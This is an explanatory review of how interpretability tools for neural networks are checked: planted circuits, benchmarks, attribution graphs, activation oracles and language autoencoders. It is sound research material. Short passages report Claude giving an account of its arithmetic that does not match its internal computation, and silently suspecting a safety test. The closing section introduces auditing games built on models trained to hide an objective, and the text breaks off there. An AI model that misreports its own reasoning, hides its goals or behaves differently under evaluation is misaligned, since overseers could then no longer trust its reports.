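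| Effect of damaging one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| No game fails | about 1,565 |

Each transistor in this chip belongs to some simple circuit, such as one that adds two binary digits, and any program may use that circuit. The lesion result therefore doesn't show that the 186 transistors specialise in Donkey Kong, though a neuroscientist might draw that conclusion about brain cells that an animal needed for only one behaviour. Suppose a transistor handles the carry into the highest digit of a sum. A game would need it only if it added a large number while starting up. The lesion result would be real and repeatable, but it would depend on which three games the researchers had tried.

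The other methods also produced results that would look respectable in a study of the brain:

| Method | Result | What the known design adds |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | There is one physical type, and the groups mix local and global wiring |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors track brightness closely | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting it |
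| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like those of a brain | They are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps predict another's (Granger causality) | A map of influences between regions | Some are right, but in Pitfall the map lacks the accumulator's influence on the registers |
| Summarise all transistors by six patterns of activity | Patterns that match the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip computes |

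These mistakes can't be detected from the data alone. They are visible here because engineers know what each part does and a textbook describes what a good explanation of a processor looks like. Jonas and Kording compared their results with that explanation and judged, without a numerical score, that they fell well short of it. They also point out that they would have learned more from lesions if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was executing. Interpretability researchers have that kind of control, since they can compare two sentences that differ only in the order of two names.

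### A program turned into weights

Researchers can get a transformer with a known mechanism by writing the program first. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language designed to match what transformers can do. Tracr turns instructions that change the value at each position separately into feed-forward layers, and instructions that select positions and average their values into attention heads.

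Their main example computes, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The program has two steps. It first sets a variable called is_x to 1 wherever the token is "x" and to 0 elsewhere. It then averages is_x over the current position and all earlier ones. For the input "x a c x", the values are:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
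| Fraction so far | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Tracr lists the values that each variable can take and translates each step into a ready-made block of weights. It arranges the blocks in layers so that each step comes after the ones it depends on, and gives each variable its own place in the residual stream. The network for this program keeps 14 numbers per position, of which twelve hold the input, one holds is_x, and one holds the fraction. The first feed-forward layer reads the token and writes is_x. An attention head in the next layer gives equal weight to the current position and every earlier one, so its average of is_x is the fraction. The first attention layer and the last feed-forward layer do nothing.

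This gives researchers a complete set of correct answers to check the tools against. A circuit search should return one feed-forward layer and one attention head, and a description of the number that holds is_x can be checked as right or wrong.

Compiled networks are too easy a test, though, because most of their weights and activations are exactly zero and no two variables share a direction. A search method can do well on them by discarding whatever has no effect. The perfect recoveries that Miller and colleagues reported for compiled transformers are therefore weak evidence that the methods work on language models. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, which forces variables to overlap. But this leaves the rest of the structure unchanged, including the parts that have no effect.

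### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, took a middle course between writing the weights and letting training find its own solution. They start with a known circuit, usually one from Tracr, and assign each of its parts to an attention head or feed-forward layer in a new, larger transformer. They then train the new network with three losses:

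1. The behaviour loss penalises wrong answers.
2. The interchange loss concerns the parts assigned to the circuit. The training procedure replaces one part's activation with its value for another input, makes the same swap in the known circuit, and penalises any difference between the two outputs.
3. The strictness loss concerns all the other parts. The procedure swaps one of their activations in the same way and penalises any change in the output.

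The third loss, the strictness loss, is new. It is needed because a network can satisfy the first two losses even when parts outside the intended circuit affect its output. Suppose part A should compute 3*x* + 2 and the other parts should have no effect. The network adds the outputs of three parts: A outputs 3*x* + 2, B outputs *x*, and C outputs −*x*. For *x* = 1, the sum is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5, which is right. Replacing A's activation with its activation from *x* = 4 gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, which matches the circuit. The network therefore satisfies the first two losses. But replacing only B's activation with its activation from *x* = 4 gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, although B should have no effect. The strictness loss penalises this until B and C stop affecting the answer.

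InterpBench contains 86 of these networks. One implements a simplified version of the circuit for indirect objects, and the others implement programs for tasks such as removing repeated words or spotting spam by its keywords. For the program that counts "x", Gupta and colleagues measured how much the spread of weights in one layer differed from that in an ordinarily trained network. The InterpBench network scored 0.16 and the compiled one 6.87, where 0 means identical. The InterpBench network therefore avoids an obvious artefact of compiled networks, but two networks can have the same spread of weights and work in completely different ways.

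The planted circuits are also less certain than the word "known" implies. The networks were trained so that swapping a single part outside the circuit would not change the output, and it hardly ever did. But when Gupta and colleagues replaced all the outside parts with their averages at once, accuracy ranged from 63% to 100% across the 14 networks that sort inputs into categories. The network that counts "x" got none of its fractions right to within 0.05, and 84% right to within 0.25. In another network, setting a single outside part to zero changed every output.

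This has two plausible explanations. The strictness loss allows a part outside the circuit to contribute a constant, which swapping preserves and zeroing removes. Training also swapped only one outside part at a time, so effects too small to notice separately could add up. (For 69 networks added later, the researchers swapped many outside parts together, partly to discourage backup mechanisms.) The planted circuit therefore reliably shows which parts carry information about the input, but it doesn't include everything the network needs to produce its answers.

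### Five search methods and sixteen answer keys

Even an imperfect planted circuit is a better standard than a circuit worked out by hand, which researchers previously used to score automatic search methods. One such hand-derived circuit identifies indirect objects in GPT-2 small. When Gupta and colleagues swapped the activations of individual parts of that model, some parts outside the circuit affected the answer more than some inside it.

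They tried five search methods on 16 InterpBench networks. ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and Edge-SP are the four methods that Geng and colleagues later used in their study of misranked circuits, and Node-SP is a version of Edge-SP that selects whole parts instead of connections. Each method ranks the connections by importance. The score, called the AUROC, is the probability that a connection in the true circuit ranks above one outside it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. ACDC did best overall:

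| ACDC compared with | Chance that ACDC's score is higher, for networks picked at random | Chance of so large a difference by luck |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 56% | 9.9% |
| Edge-SP | 54% | 2.8% |
| Node-SP | 74% | 0.04% |
| EAP | 91% | 0.006% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC is significantly better than both versions of SP. The evidence for Edge-SP is weak, because 54% is close to chance and a p-value of 2.8% would not be significant after correcting for the four comparisons in the table. The results do clearly separate three good methods from two worse ones, which earlier tests could not do. In those tests, which covered a handful of tasks including compiled networks, ACDC and SP seemed about equally good.

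ACDC generally did better on the compiled networks than on the InterpBench networks. When it ranked connections, it scored at least as high on the compiled version of a task as on the InterpBench version in all but five cases. When it ranked whole parts, the same was true for almost every task.

EAP's poor results call for more caution, because the way the researchers planted the circuits may have caused them. EAP depends on gradients, and Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small. They suspect this is because they trained the networks until every swap gave the right result. Gradients need not be this small in an ordinary network.

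### Scoring without a full answer key

No real language model has a known mechanism to check tools against, so *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) offers a substitute, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It uses four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and a small network with a planted circuit. The four tasks are identifying indirect objects, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. The benchmark fixes the replacement input for every example so that researchers can't improve a score by choosing a different one. It also keeps part of the test data private, and for indirect objects the private data contain names absent from the public data.

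The first track is for methods that find circuits. For each method, the benchmark tests circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. It computes the faithfulness of each as

*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(empty))

where *m* is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to the replacement input, and "empty" means that every part has its replaced activation. A circuit with *f* = 1 prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model does. The benchmark then plots *f* against size and computes two scores. The performance ratio is the area under the curve, and it rewards circuits that do the task well. The distance is the area between the curve and 1, and it rewards circuits that behave like the model. If *f* is 1.5 for half the range of sizes and 0.5 for the other half, the performance ratio is 1 but the distance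 is 0.5.

Both scores weight all circuit sizes equally, from 0 to 100% of the connections, so they depend mostly on large circuits. Circuits with fewer than a tenth of the connections, which are the ones a person might hope to understand, account for only a tenth of the area. The equal weighting also explains why random rankings score a distance of around 0.75. If a method's circuits recover nothing until they contain half the network, and *f* then rises in a straight line to 1, the distance is exactly 0.75.

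Methods that estimate the importance of each connection from gradients did best, together with those that learn which parts to keep. These are some of the distances for indirect objects, alongside the AUROC for the planted circuit, as Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report them:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Planted circuit (AUROC) |
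|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| EAP, with averages | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| EAP, with resampling | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG (inputs), with resampling | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG (activations), with resampling | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The last column is the most informative because the right answer is known only for the planted network. The best distances in the language models are nearly perfect, but in the planted network the same methods rank a wrong connection above a right one between 19% and 29% of the time. The order of the methods also changes. EAP with averages has the worst distance of the four in every language model, partly because the benchmark always tests circuits by resampling, yet it does better than two of the others on the planted circuit. One small network is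 too little evidence to say which method is better, but it is enough to show that a circuit can reproduce a model's preference almost exactly even when the method has not identified the right connections.

In the 2025 shared task, a public competition on the benchmark, three teams entered eight new methods for finding circuits. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the rankings of several existing methods and got the highest performance ratios, such as 1.88 for indirect objects in Qwen, where the best existing method had 1.63. Nikankin and colleagues got very low distances by resampling the training data and dropping connections that sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths through the network instead of single connections.

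Arad and colleagues write that every submission matched or beat the strongest existing methods, but their tables include exceptions. The path method had a distance of 0.57 on indirect objects in Qwen, close to that of a random ranking. Nikankin's method had a distance of 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. There was also little room for improvement on indirect objects, the only task that could be used with all four language models.

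A high performance ratio is an odd goal for someone who wants to explain a model. In GPT-2 small, the averaged rankings had a ratio of 2.43, which means that their circuits favored the right name, on average, more than twice as strongly as the whole model did. The same method had a distance of 0.03. Circuits with an average *f* of 2.43 must be at least 1.43 away from the model on average, so the two scores must come from different circuits. Mueller and colleagues intend this, because they treat finding what helps a model and finding everything that affects it as separate aims. A method can therefore lead both rankings without producing any one circuit with both scores.

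### Sparse autoencoders against plain numbers

The benchmark's second track tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable. A researcher submits a way of translating activations into features and says which features hold the variable. For example, the researcher might claim that certain features hold the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Suppose the options are labelled A to D and the right answer is fourth. The benchmark can replace the values of those features with their values from a question whose options are labelled W to Z and whose right answer is second. If the features hold the position, the model should now answer B. If they hold the label, it should answer X. The track also includes questions about cities, where a method must, for instance, change the continent the model gives for Paris without changing the language.

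Distributed alignment search did best. SAE features did no better than "neurons", Mueller and colleagues' term for the individual, untransformed numbers in an activation. In the residual stream, those numbers need not mean anything on their own, so they are a weak baseline for a tool meant to find meaningful directions.

The comparison with distributed alignment search is less fair to SAEs, because that method trains on examples of the variable it has to find and optimises the same kind of swap that the benchmark scores. An SAE learns its dictionary without any information about which variable will be tested. Defenders of SAEs can reasonably argue that they do a different job, since a researcher who already knows which variable to look for has less need of a dictionary. That argument doesn't apply to the comparison with plain numbers, which had no training on the variable either.

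In the shared task, one team made large gains on this track, partly by using non-linear translations. These raise the problem that Sutter and colleagues found with flexible maps. The benchmark's private names for indirect objects should expose the crudest cases, but the other tasks offer less protection if their private examples resemble the public ones.

### Does success on a planted mechanism carry over?

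The main objection to all of these tests is that planted mechanisms are tidier than the ones training produces. Each InterpBench network performs a single task, while a language model uses the same parts for a huge number of tasks. The planted circuits are also more concentrated. In the InterpBench network for indirect objects, swapping the activation of a typical part of the circuit changes the answer 99% of the time. For a typical part of Wang's circuit in GPT-2 small, the figure is 1.4%. Some of this gap arises because a part is a whole layer in the planted network but usually a single attention head in GPT-2. Gupta and colleagues also think the real circuit may be more spread out or have more backups, and Wang's experiments with the name movers support this.

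There is some evidence that success on one kind of network does not fully carry over to another. ACDC mostly scored lower on InterpBench than on compiled networks for the same tasks, and methods that had seemed equal on the compiled networks performed differently on InterpBench. The difference between InterpBench's networks and a language model is far larger. Good results on planted circuits are evidence that a tool can work on at least some networks, which many tools have never been shown to do, but nobody can translate those results into an error rate for a chatbot.

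A tool's failure on a known network is more informative than its success. Gupta and colleagues describe their benchmark as a worst-case analysis, because a method that can't find a circuit in a tiny network with one task is unlikely to find one in a large model. Jonas and Kording similarly argue that methods which can't explain a simple processor are unlikely to explain a brain. They accept that brains differ from chips in many ways, such as being noisy and having hundreds of cell types, but most of these differences should make the chip easier to explain.

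This argument is sound as long as the known case is easier for the tool being tested. EAP is a likely exception. It came last on the InterpBench networks, whose gradients are tiny, but on the benchmark's planted network, plain EAP scored 0.73 and one version of its refinement scored 0.71. SAEs would be another exception, because networks with a single task have too few features for a dictionary to be useful. Gupta and colleagues left SAEs out for this reason. Tests with thousands of artificial features, like the one by Korznikov and colleagues, suit SAEs better. Researchers can also plant a behaviour in a full language model, which keeps the rest of the model as messy as training left it.

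When a tool fails on a known mechanism, researchers should therefore find out why and check whether the same cause exists in the networks they care about. Tiny gradients may not occur in those networks, but the cause of the misleading lesions does. In a language model, as in a 1970s chip, a part that serves many purposes will look specialised to anyone who tests only three of them.

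## How are tools that explain in diagrams or in words checked?

A circuit search returns a ranking of connections, which researchers can compare with a planted circuit. Some newer tools return something easier to read, such as a diagram of the steps behind one answer, a list of words the model is close to outputting, or a paragraph of plain English. These tools rely on a second trained system or an approximation fitted to many examples, so a diagram or paragraph that makes sense may describe that system or approximation rather than the network.

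### A stand-in with readable parts

The best-known diagrams are the attribution graphs that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed at Anthropic. To draw one, they first train a substitute for the network's feed-forward layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder (SAE), it uses a few active items from a large dictionary, which Ameisen and colleagues call features. But instead of reconstructing activations, it takes the input to a feed-forward layer and predicts that layer's output, so it replaces a piece of the computation. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that feed-forward layer and every later one:

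*a*(*l*) = JumpReLU(*W*ₑ(*l*) *x*(*l*))

*ŷ*(*l*) = *W*(1→*l*) *a*(1) + *W*(2→*l*) *a*(2) + … + *W*(*l*→*l*) *a*(*l*)

Here *x*(*l*) is the residual stream at layer *l*, *a*(*l*) lists the strengths of the features that read from it, and *ŷ*(*l*) is the predicted output of feed-forward layer *l*. JumpReLU sets every strength below a threshold to zero. Training penalises wrong predictions at every layer and, as in an SAE, the use of many features at once.

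The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features and an error of 21.7%. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the research model with the transcoder in place of its feed-forward layers, the most likely next token was the same as the original's on 50% of test prompts. (They had left out prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so agreement on easy text is probably higher.)

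A substitute that disagrees with the model half the time can't explain the model's answers, so the researchers build a corrected version, the local replacement model, for each prompt they study. It reuses the attention weights from the original network's run on that prompt and adds an error term at every feed-forward layer, equal to the difference between the real output and the transcoder's prediction.

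With these corrections, the local replacement model produces exactly the same output as the original, however bad the features are. Suppose a feed-forward layer outputs 10 and the features predict 8, so the error term is 2. Someone then changes an earlier activation, and the layer's real output falls to 4 while the features predict 6. The error term is still 2, so the corrected prediction is 8, which is 4 too high. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the graphs as hypotheses and test them by intervening on the original network.

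### How Claude adds 36 and 59

An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model produces one output token from one prompt. The nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the likely outputs. A connection's strength is its source's activation multiplied by a weight, so a feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 contributes 3 to its target. Because the researchers hold the attention weights fixed, these contributions add up to the target's total input.

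Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a pruning step keeps only the nodes and connections that most influence the output. Researchers have to judge how much to keep. A graph's completeness score would be 1 if the features shown accounted for all the input to the important nodes. For one prompt about an acronym, the score was 0.83 with 137 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. After pruning, the researchers group nodes with similar roles by hand.

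*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, includes the example of 36 + 59. The graph for this sum has two main paths. One works with approximate sizes and ends in features for a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "lookup table" feature for that pair, which activates features for a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

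When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but it doesn't match the graph. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, while its way of doing sums developed as training adjusted its weights, and nothing in training forced the two to agree.

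We can't tell from the mismatch alone which account is right, since the graph describes a stand-in for the model. The evidence for the graph comes from interventions on the real model. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the whole last-digit path weakened and the path for approximate size stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, as one might expect if it were now adding 9 to 9 in the last place. But reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 we would expect by the same reasoning, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

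A citation provided a better test. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active when the model had to give the year of volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count up from 1959. The right answer is 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for 6 and 9 with features for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The label, which came from plain sums, correctly predicted the effect of a change in a text that contains no sum.

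Addition features are unusually easy to label, because Ameisen and colleagues could run every feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. When they had relied on examples from ordinary text, they had mislabelled a feature for the pair 6 and 9 as one for sums ending in 5. The two are hard to tell apart in text because a 5 tends to follow in both cases. The researchers expect worse confusion over the dozens of features related to refusing requests, for which nobody can list all the inputs.

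### How often the graphs hold up

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published cases as successes, but say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The estimate is informal, and a team with different standards for what counts as satisfying might reach a different figure.

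Many of the failures involve attention. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later has "Aunt" again, the model predicts "Sally". It attends to the earlier "Sally" because that word came after "Aunt". The graph traces the prediction to the earlier "Sally" but can't show why the model attended there, because the attention weights are fixed at their values from the original run. Other failures involve error terms. When the researchers disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

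Ameisen and colleagues came closest to measuring a rate of agreement. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph and recorded the effect on later features. The influence shown in the graph and the measured effect had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 means that both rank the pairs of features in the same order.

Part of such agreement can be automatic. To intervene on a feature, the researchers change its contribution, then hold the outputs of the feed-forward layers fixed up to a chosen layer and keep the attention weights fixed. The direct effect of one feature on another then comes from the same fixed weights that they used to draw the connection, so it is almost bound to agree with the graph. Suppose that, in the graph, feature A raises B, B raises C, and C raises the output "Austin". Removing A will lower B even if the graph is a poor account of the model. The test of the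 graph is whether C and "Austin" fall too, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to effects on the model's actual output.

The researchers also had some freedom in choosing their interventions. They usually changed a whole group of features, tried several ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect. They varied the strength of the change too. In the acronym example, reversing one group had little effect on the answer at normal strength and a visible effect only at five times that strength. Such choices can be reasonable, because a group of features may capture only part of what the model uses, but they make it easier to get a confirming result.

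In rhyming poems, Lindsey and colleagues found features for a rhyming word that were active before the model began the line ending in that word. To test their effect, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the transcoder lacked the right features or because the model doesn't always plan.

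Ameisen and colleagues also applied the same changes to the local replacement model and the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8). The differences grew with each further layer, and the effects differed more in size than in direction. A graph is therefore better evidence for a short step than for a long chain of steps.

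### A graph of a mechanism that people already knew

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on the Greater-Than task about years in GPT-2 small. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had partly reverse-engineered how the model does this task. They found neurons that lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise the scores of years after it.

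Goodfire trained a transcoder with 589,824 features, which predicted the right token 59% of the time. The team drew a graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and picked out the most influential features. They then measured which years each feature promoted for about a hundred different starting years. These are four of the results:

| What the feature does | How it compares with the known mechanism |
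|---|---|
| Promotes years after about 12, and most strongly those after 60, almost regardless of the starting year | Right for 1711, but it also promotes 62 when the war began in 1790 |
| Promotes years near 11, but only when the starting year is 11 | More like an entry in a table than a comparison |
| Promotes early years when the starting year is below 27 | Pushes the wrong way, yet ranks 14th of 137 in influence |
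| Promotes even years after an odd starting year | No clear counterpart |

The graph led to relevant features without the laborious experiments of the original study, and Goodfire counts the replication as support for the method. But someone who saw only the graph for 1711 and the texts that most activate the first feature would probably conclude that the feature compares two years. Testing the feature on other starting years shows that it mostly favours large numbers. Goodfire suggests that choosing features across many prompts might produce a cleaner picture. The measurement may also mislead, because it is applied to each feature in isolation and was developed for ordinary transformers.

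Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have published further replications and extensions. Another response is to drop the stand-in and trace circuits directly through the network's neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, and report that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Because neurons are part of the network itself, the graph needs no error terms for what features fail to reconstruct. The method still relies on gradients, which only approximate the effect of a large change. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons did worse than transcoders on all their measures, but they used a simple baseline that set every weakly active neuron to zero.

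### From spider to ant

Attribution graphs rely on a trained dictionary. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, which uses the model's own vocabulary instead. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens identifies the concepts a model is "poised to verbalize" by measuring an activation's average effect on later outputs across many contexts.

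A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Each entry gives how fast one output number changes when one input number rises slightly. In outline, the lens averages these rates over many texts and multiplies the averages by the activation at hand:

reading for a word = activation × average rate of change of that word's score

For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers. In three texts, the first number raises the later score for "spider" at rates of 3, 1 and 2, which average 2. The second number's rates are −1, 0 and 1, which average 0. If the activation is (1.5, 4), the reading for "spider" is 1.5 × 2 + 4 × 0 = 3.

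Averaging lets the lens show a word that the model isn't about to output in the current text, because the word only has to become more likely across many texts. Gurnee and colleagues report that the strongest readings form a small, changing set of words that are neither copies of the prompt nor predictions of the next token. But averaging can also hide an effect in a particular text. In the text where the second number's rate is 1, an activation of 4 would add 4 to the score for "spider", and the lens would show none of it.

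Gurnee and colleagues changed patterns inside the model to test whether it uses the words the lens shows, since a readable list of words isn't evidence that it does. In the best-known example, the model has to say how many legs an animal has, and the lens shows "spider". When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from eight to six.

This result is stronger than the typical one from a search for a direction that changes the answer, because the researchers chose this direction for its tendency to make the model say "ant", not for its effect on the answer. If the direction did nothing else, the model would have answered "ant". The change to "six" suggests that later layers take the animal from this pattern and supply the matching number of legs. Lindsey and colleagues had made a similar swap with features from attribution graphs. When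 they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model named Sacramento instead of Austin as the capital of the state that contains Dallas.

The swap does not show how the model gets from the animal to the number. Ants and the number six may occur together so often that the pattern for "ant" raises the score for "six" with no intermediate step. Asking different questions helps to rule this out, because such a direct effect would be the same whatever the question. Anthropic reports that once the pattern for France is present, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. A single swap that gave the right new answer to all three questions would be hard to explain by association alone.

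A successful swap also doesn't show that the model normally depends on the pattern. An inserted signal can have an effect through a pathway that the model doesn't ordinarily use, like the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues found. Removing the patterns tests this dependence more directly. According to Anthropic, a model without them still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but lost its more demanding abilities. The patterns therefore seem to matter for some tasks, while most of what the model does takes place outside them. A swap tests only a word that the lens showed, so it can't measure how many concepts the lens misses. A concept with no word of its own might not appear at all, or might appear under the word for a related concept.

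Outsiders have started to check the work. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on Anthropic's comparison of these patterns to a theory of human consciousness. They exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey before publication, and the report changed partly in response.

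### Asking a second model about the first

Someone still has to interpret a list of words or a graph. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that tools such as SAEs and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves". Some researchers have therefore trained language models to do the explaining.

An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations from another model as input, along with a question in ordinary English, and writes an answer. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on a mixture of exercises:

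- answering questions about activations, using an earlier collection of conversations called LatentQA
- classifying activations with a yes or a no
- predicting the words that came before or after the place where the activations were recorded

Each exercise has a known answer, so training can reward the oracle for getting it right. The last exercise needs no human labels, because the answer comes from the text.

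Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on tasks far from this training. For one task, they trained a model to play Taboo, in which it must help a user guess a secret word, such as "tree", without saying it. The oracle received this model's activations and revealed both the word and the aim of the game. They found that even oracles with narrow training did well on unfamiliar tasks, and that adding more kinds of training exercise consistently improved performance.

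A secret word gives researchers a known answer to check against, which most questions about a model's internals lack. But the hints in Taboo are meant to reveal the word. If the activations come from a passage about bark and leaves, an oracle could recover those hints and guess "tree" from them. A correct guess is more convincing when the activations come from before the first hint.

### Does the answer come from the activations?

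Suppose someone gives an oracle the activations from a sentence about the Colosseum and asks which country the building is in. The oracle answers "Italy". The model under study may have represented the country at that point, or the activations may have conveyed only the building's name and the oracle supplied the country from its own training. In the second case, the oracle would look accurate even if the model under study contained no information about the Colosseum's location.

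Li and colleagues, in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), tested whether the descriptions depended on the activations by removing them and giving the describing model the original text and the same question. If a task requires information from inside the other model, the describing model should do worse without the activations. For some of the tasks researchers had used to evaluate these methods, the descriptions didn't seem to contain anything the describing model couldn't get from the text.

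The right comparison can change the meaning of a score completely, as these invented figures for one set of questions show:

| What the describing model receives | Correct answers | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 25% | General knowledge and guessing |
| The question and the text | 78% | The same, plus the text |
| The question and the activations | 80% | The same, plus whatever the activations contain |

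A score of 80% is almost no evidence of access to anything beyond the text when the baseline is 78%, though it looks like success at reading activations against a baseline of 25%. The score doesn't show that the oracle ignored the activations, since it had to learn what the text was about from somewhere, but a researcher could have got nearly all of those answers by reading the prompt.

Li and colleagues also used describing models that differ from the model under study. If the two are the same, they know the same things, so a correct answer doesn't show which one's knowledge it reflects. In one experiment, Ministral described activations from Llama 3. Li and colleagues consider using different models a promising way to find out how much one model can report about another, but conclude that it needs more work. The cleanest test would use a fact that only the model under study has learned,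 such as a secret word that the researchers chose at random.

Withholding the text isn't a complete safeguard, though. The oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that, a problem *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls text inversion. One standard training exercise gives the oracle practice at this by having it predict the words around the activation. When the text is enough to answer the question, an oracle that works this way can score as well as one that reads the other model's conclusions.

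*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) finds faults in both the LatentQA conversations and the exercise in predicting nearby words. It proposes better conversations, activations from several layers and positions at once, text written by the model under study, and a stronger signal from the activations. It describes these as partial remedies and predicts that the largest gains will come from a better exercise that needs no labels, which nobody has found yet. Until then, questions that can't be answered from the text remain the most informative test.

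### Translating an activation into words and back

A natural language autoencoder doesn't need questions with known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language-model components together at Anthropic. The verbalizer turns an activation into a written description, and the reconstructor, which receives only that description, tries to reproduce the original activation. A closer match gets a better score. An SAE works on the same idea, but uses a list of active items instead of a passage of English.

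For example, suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the reconstructor, working from the description, produces (2.5, 4). The squared error is 0.25. If the average activation is (1, 1), guessing that average instead would give an error of 2² + 3² = 13. Using the description therefore removes about 98% of the error, so it contains a lot of information about the activation.

A false description can also carry information. The verbalizer might write "a tense scene in a hospital in Ohio" for a passage that never mentions Ohio. If the reconstructor produces the same activation with or without the word "Ohio", the invented detail doesn't affect the score, so training doesn't discourage it. Because the two components train together, they might also develop a private code. If the verbalizer wrote "autumn" whenever a text was sarcastic and the reconstructor learned to interpret the word that way, the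 score would be excellent but the reader would be misled. A description that merely repeated the prompt could also allow a good reconstruction, so the objection from Li and colleagues applies here too.

Researchers can test for each of these faults. To look for a code, a researcher can have another model reword the description and check whether the reconstruction stays accurate. To look for invented details, she can make one statement false, for example by changing Ohio to Texas, and check whether the reconstruction gets worse. To measure how much the verbalizer adds, she can compare its description with one written from the prompt alone. A particular statement still needs these checks when the average score is high, because one sentence in a long description may have almost no effect on the reconstruction error.

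People often care about a particular statement in a description. According to some descriptions from Anthropic's system, Claude suspects a safety test even though its written answer doesn't mention this. The describing model could have produced that statement because the prompt looks artificial, which would lead many people to guess the same thing. For a stronger test, a researcher could remove the suspicion from the description, use the reconstructor to turn the edited description into a new activation, and put that activation into the original model to see whether its behaviour changes as the edit predicts. The swap from spider to ant passed this test.

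## Do the tools help people find behaviour hidden on purpose?

When a description of Claude's activations indicates that it suspected a safety test, researchers have no known answer to check the description against. In an auditing game, they create a known answer by training a model to have a hidden behaviour, then ask someone who hasn't been told what it is to find it. Unlike people who build networks with planted circuits, the organisers know only the behaviour they planted and not the mechanism behind it, because ordinary training produced the mechanism.

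An auditing game therefore tests only whether an investigator finds the behaviour more often with the tool than without it, a difference that *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls uplift. It can't check whether the tool describes a mechanism correctly. Even a vague or partly wrong hint counts in the tool's favour if it sends the investigator in the right direction.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

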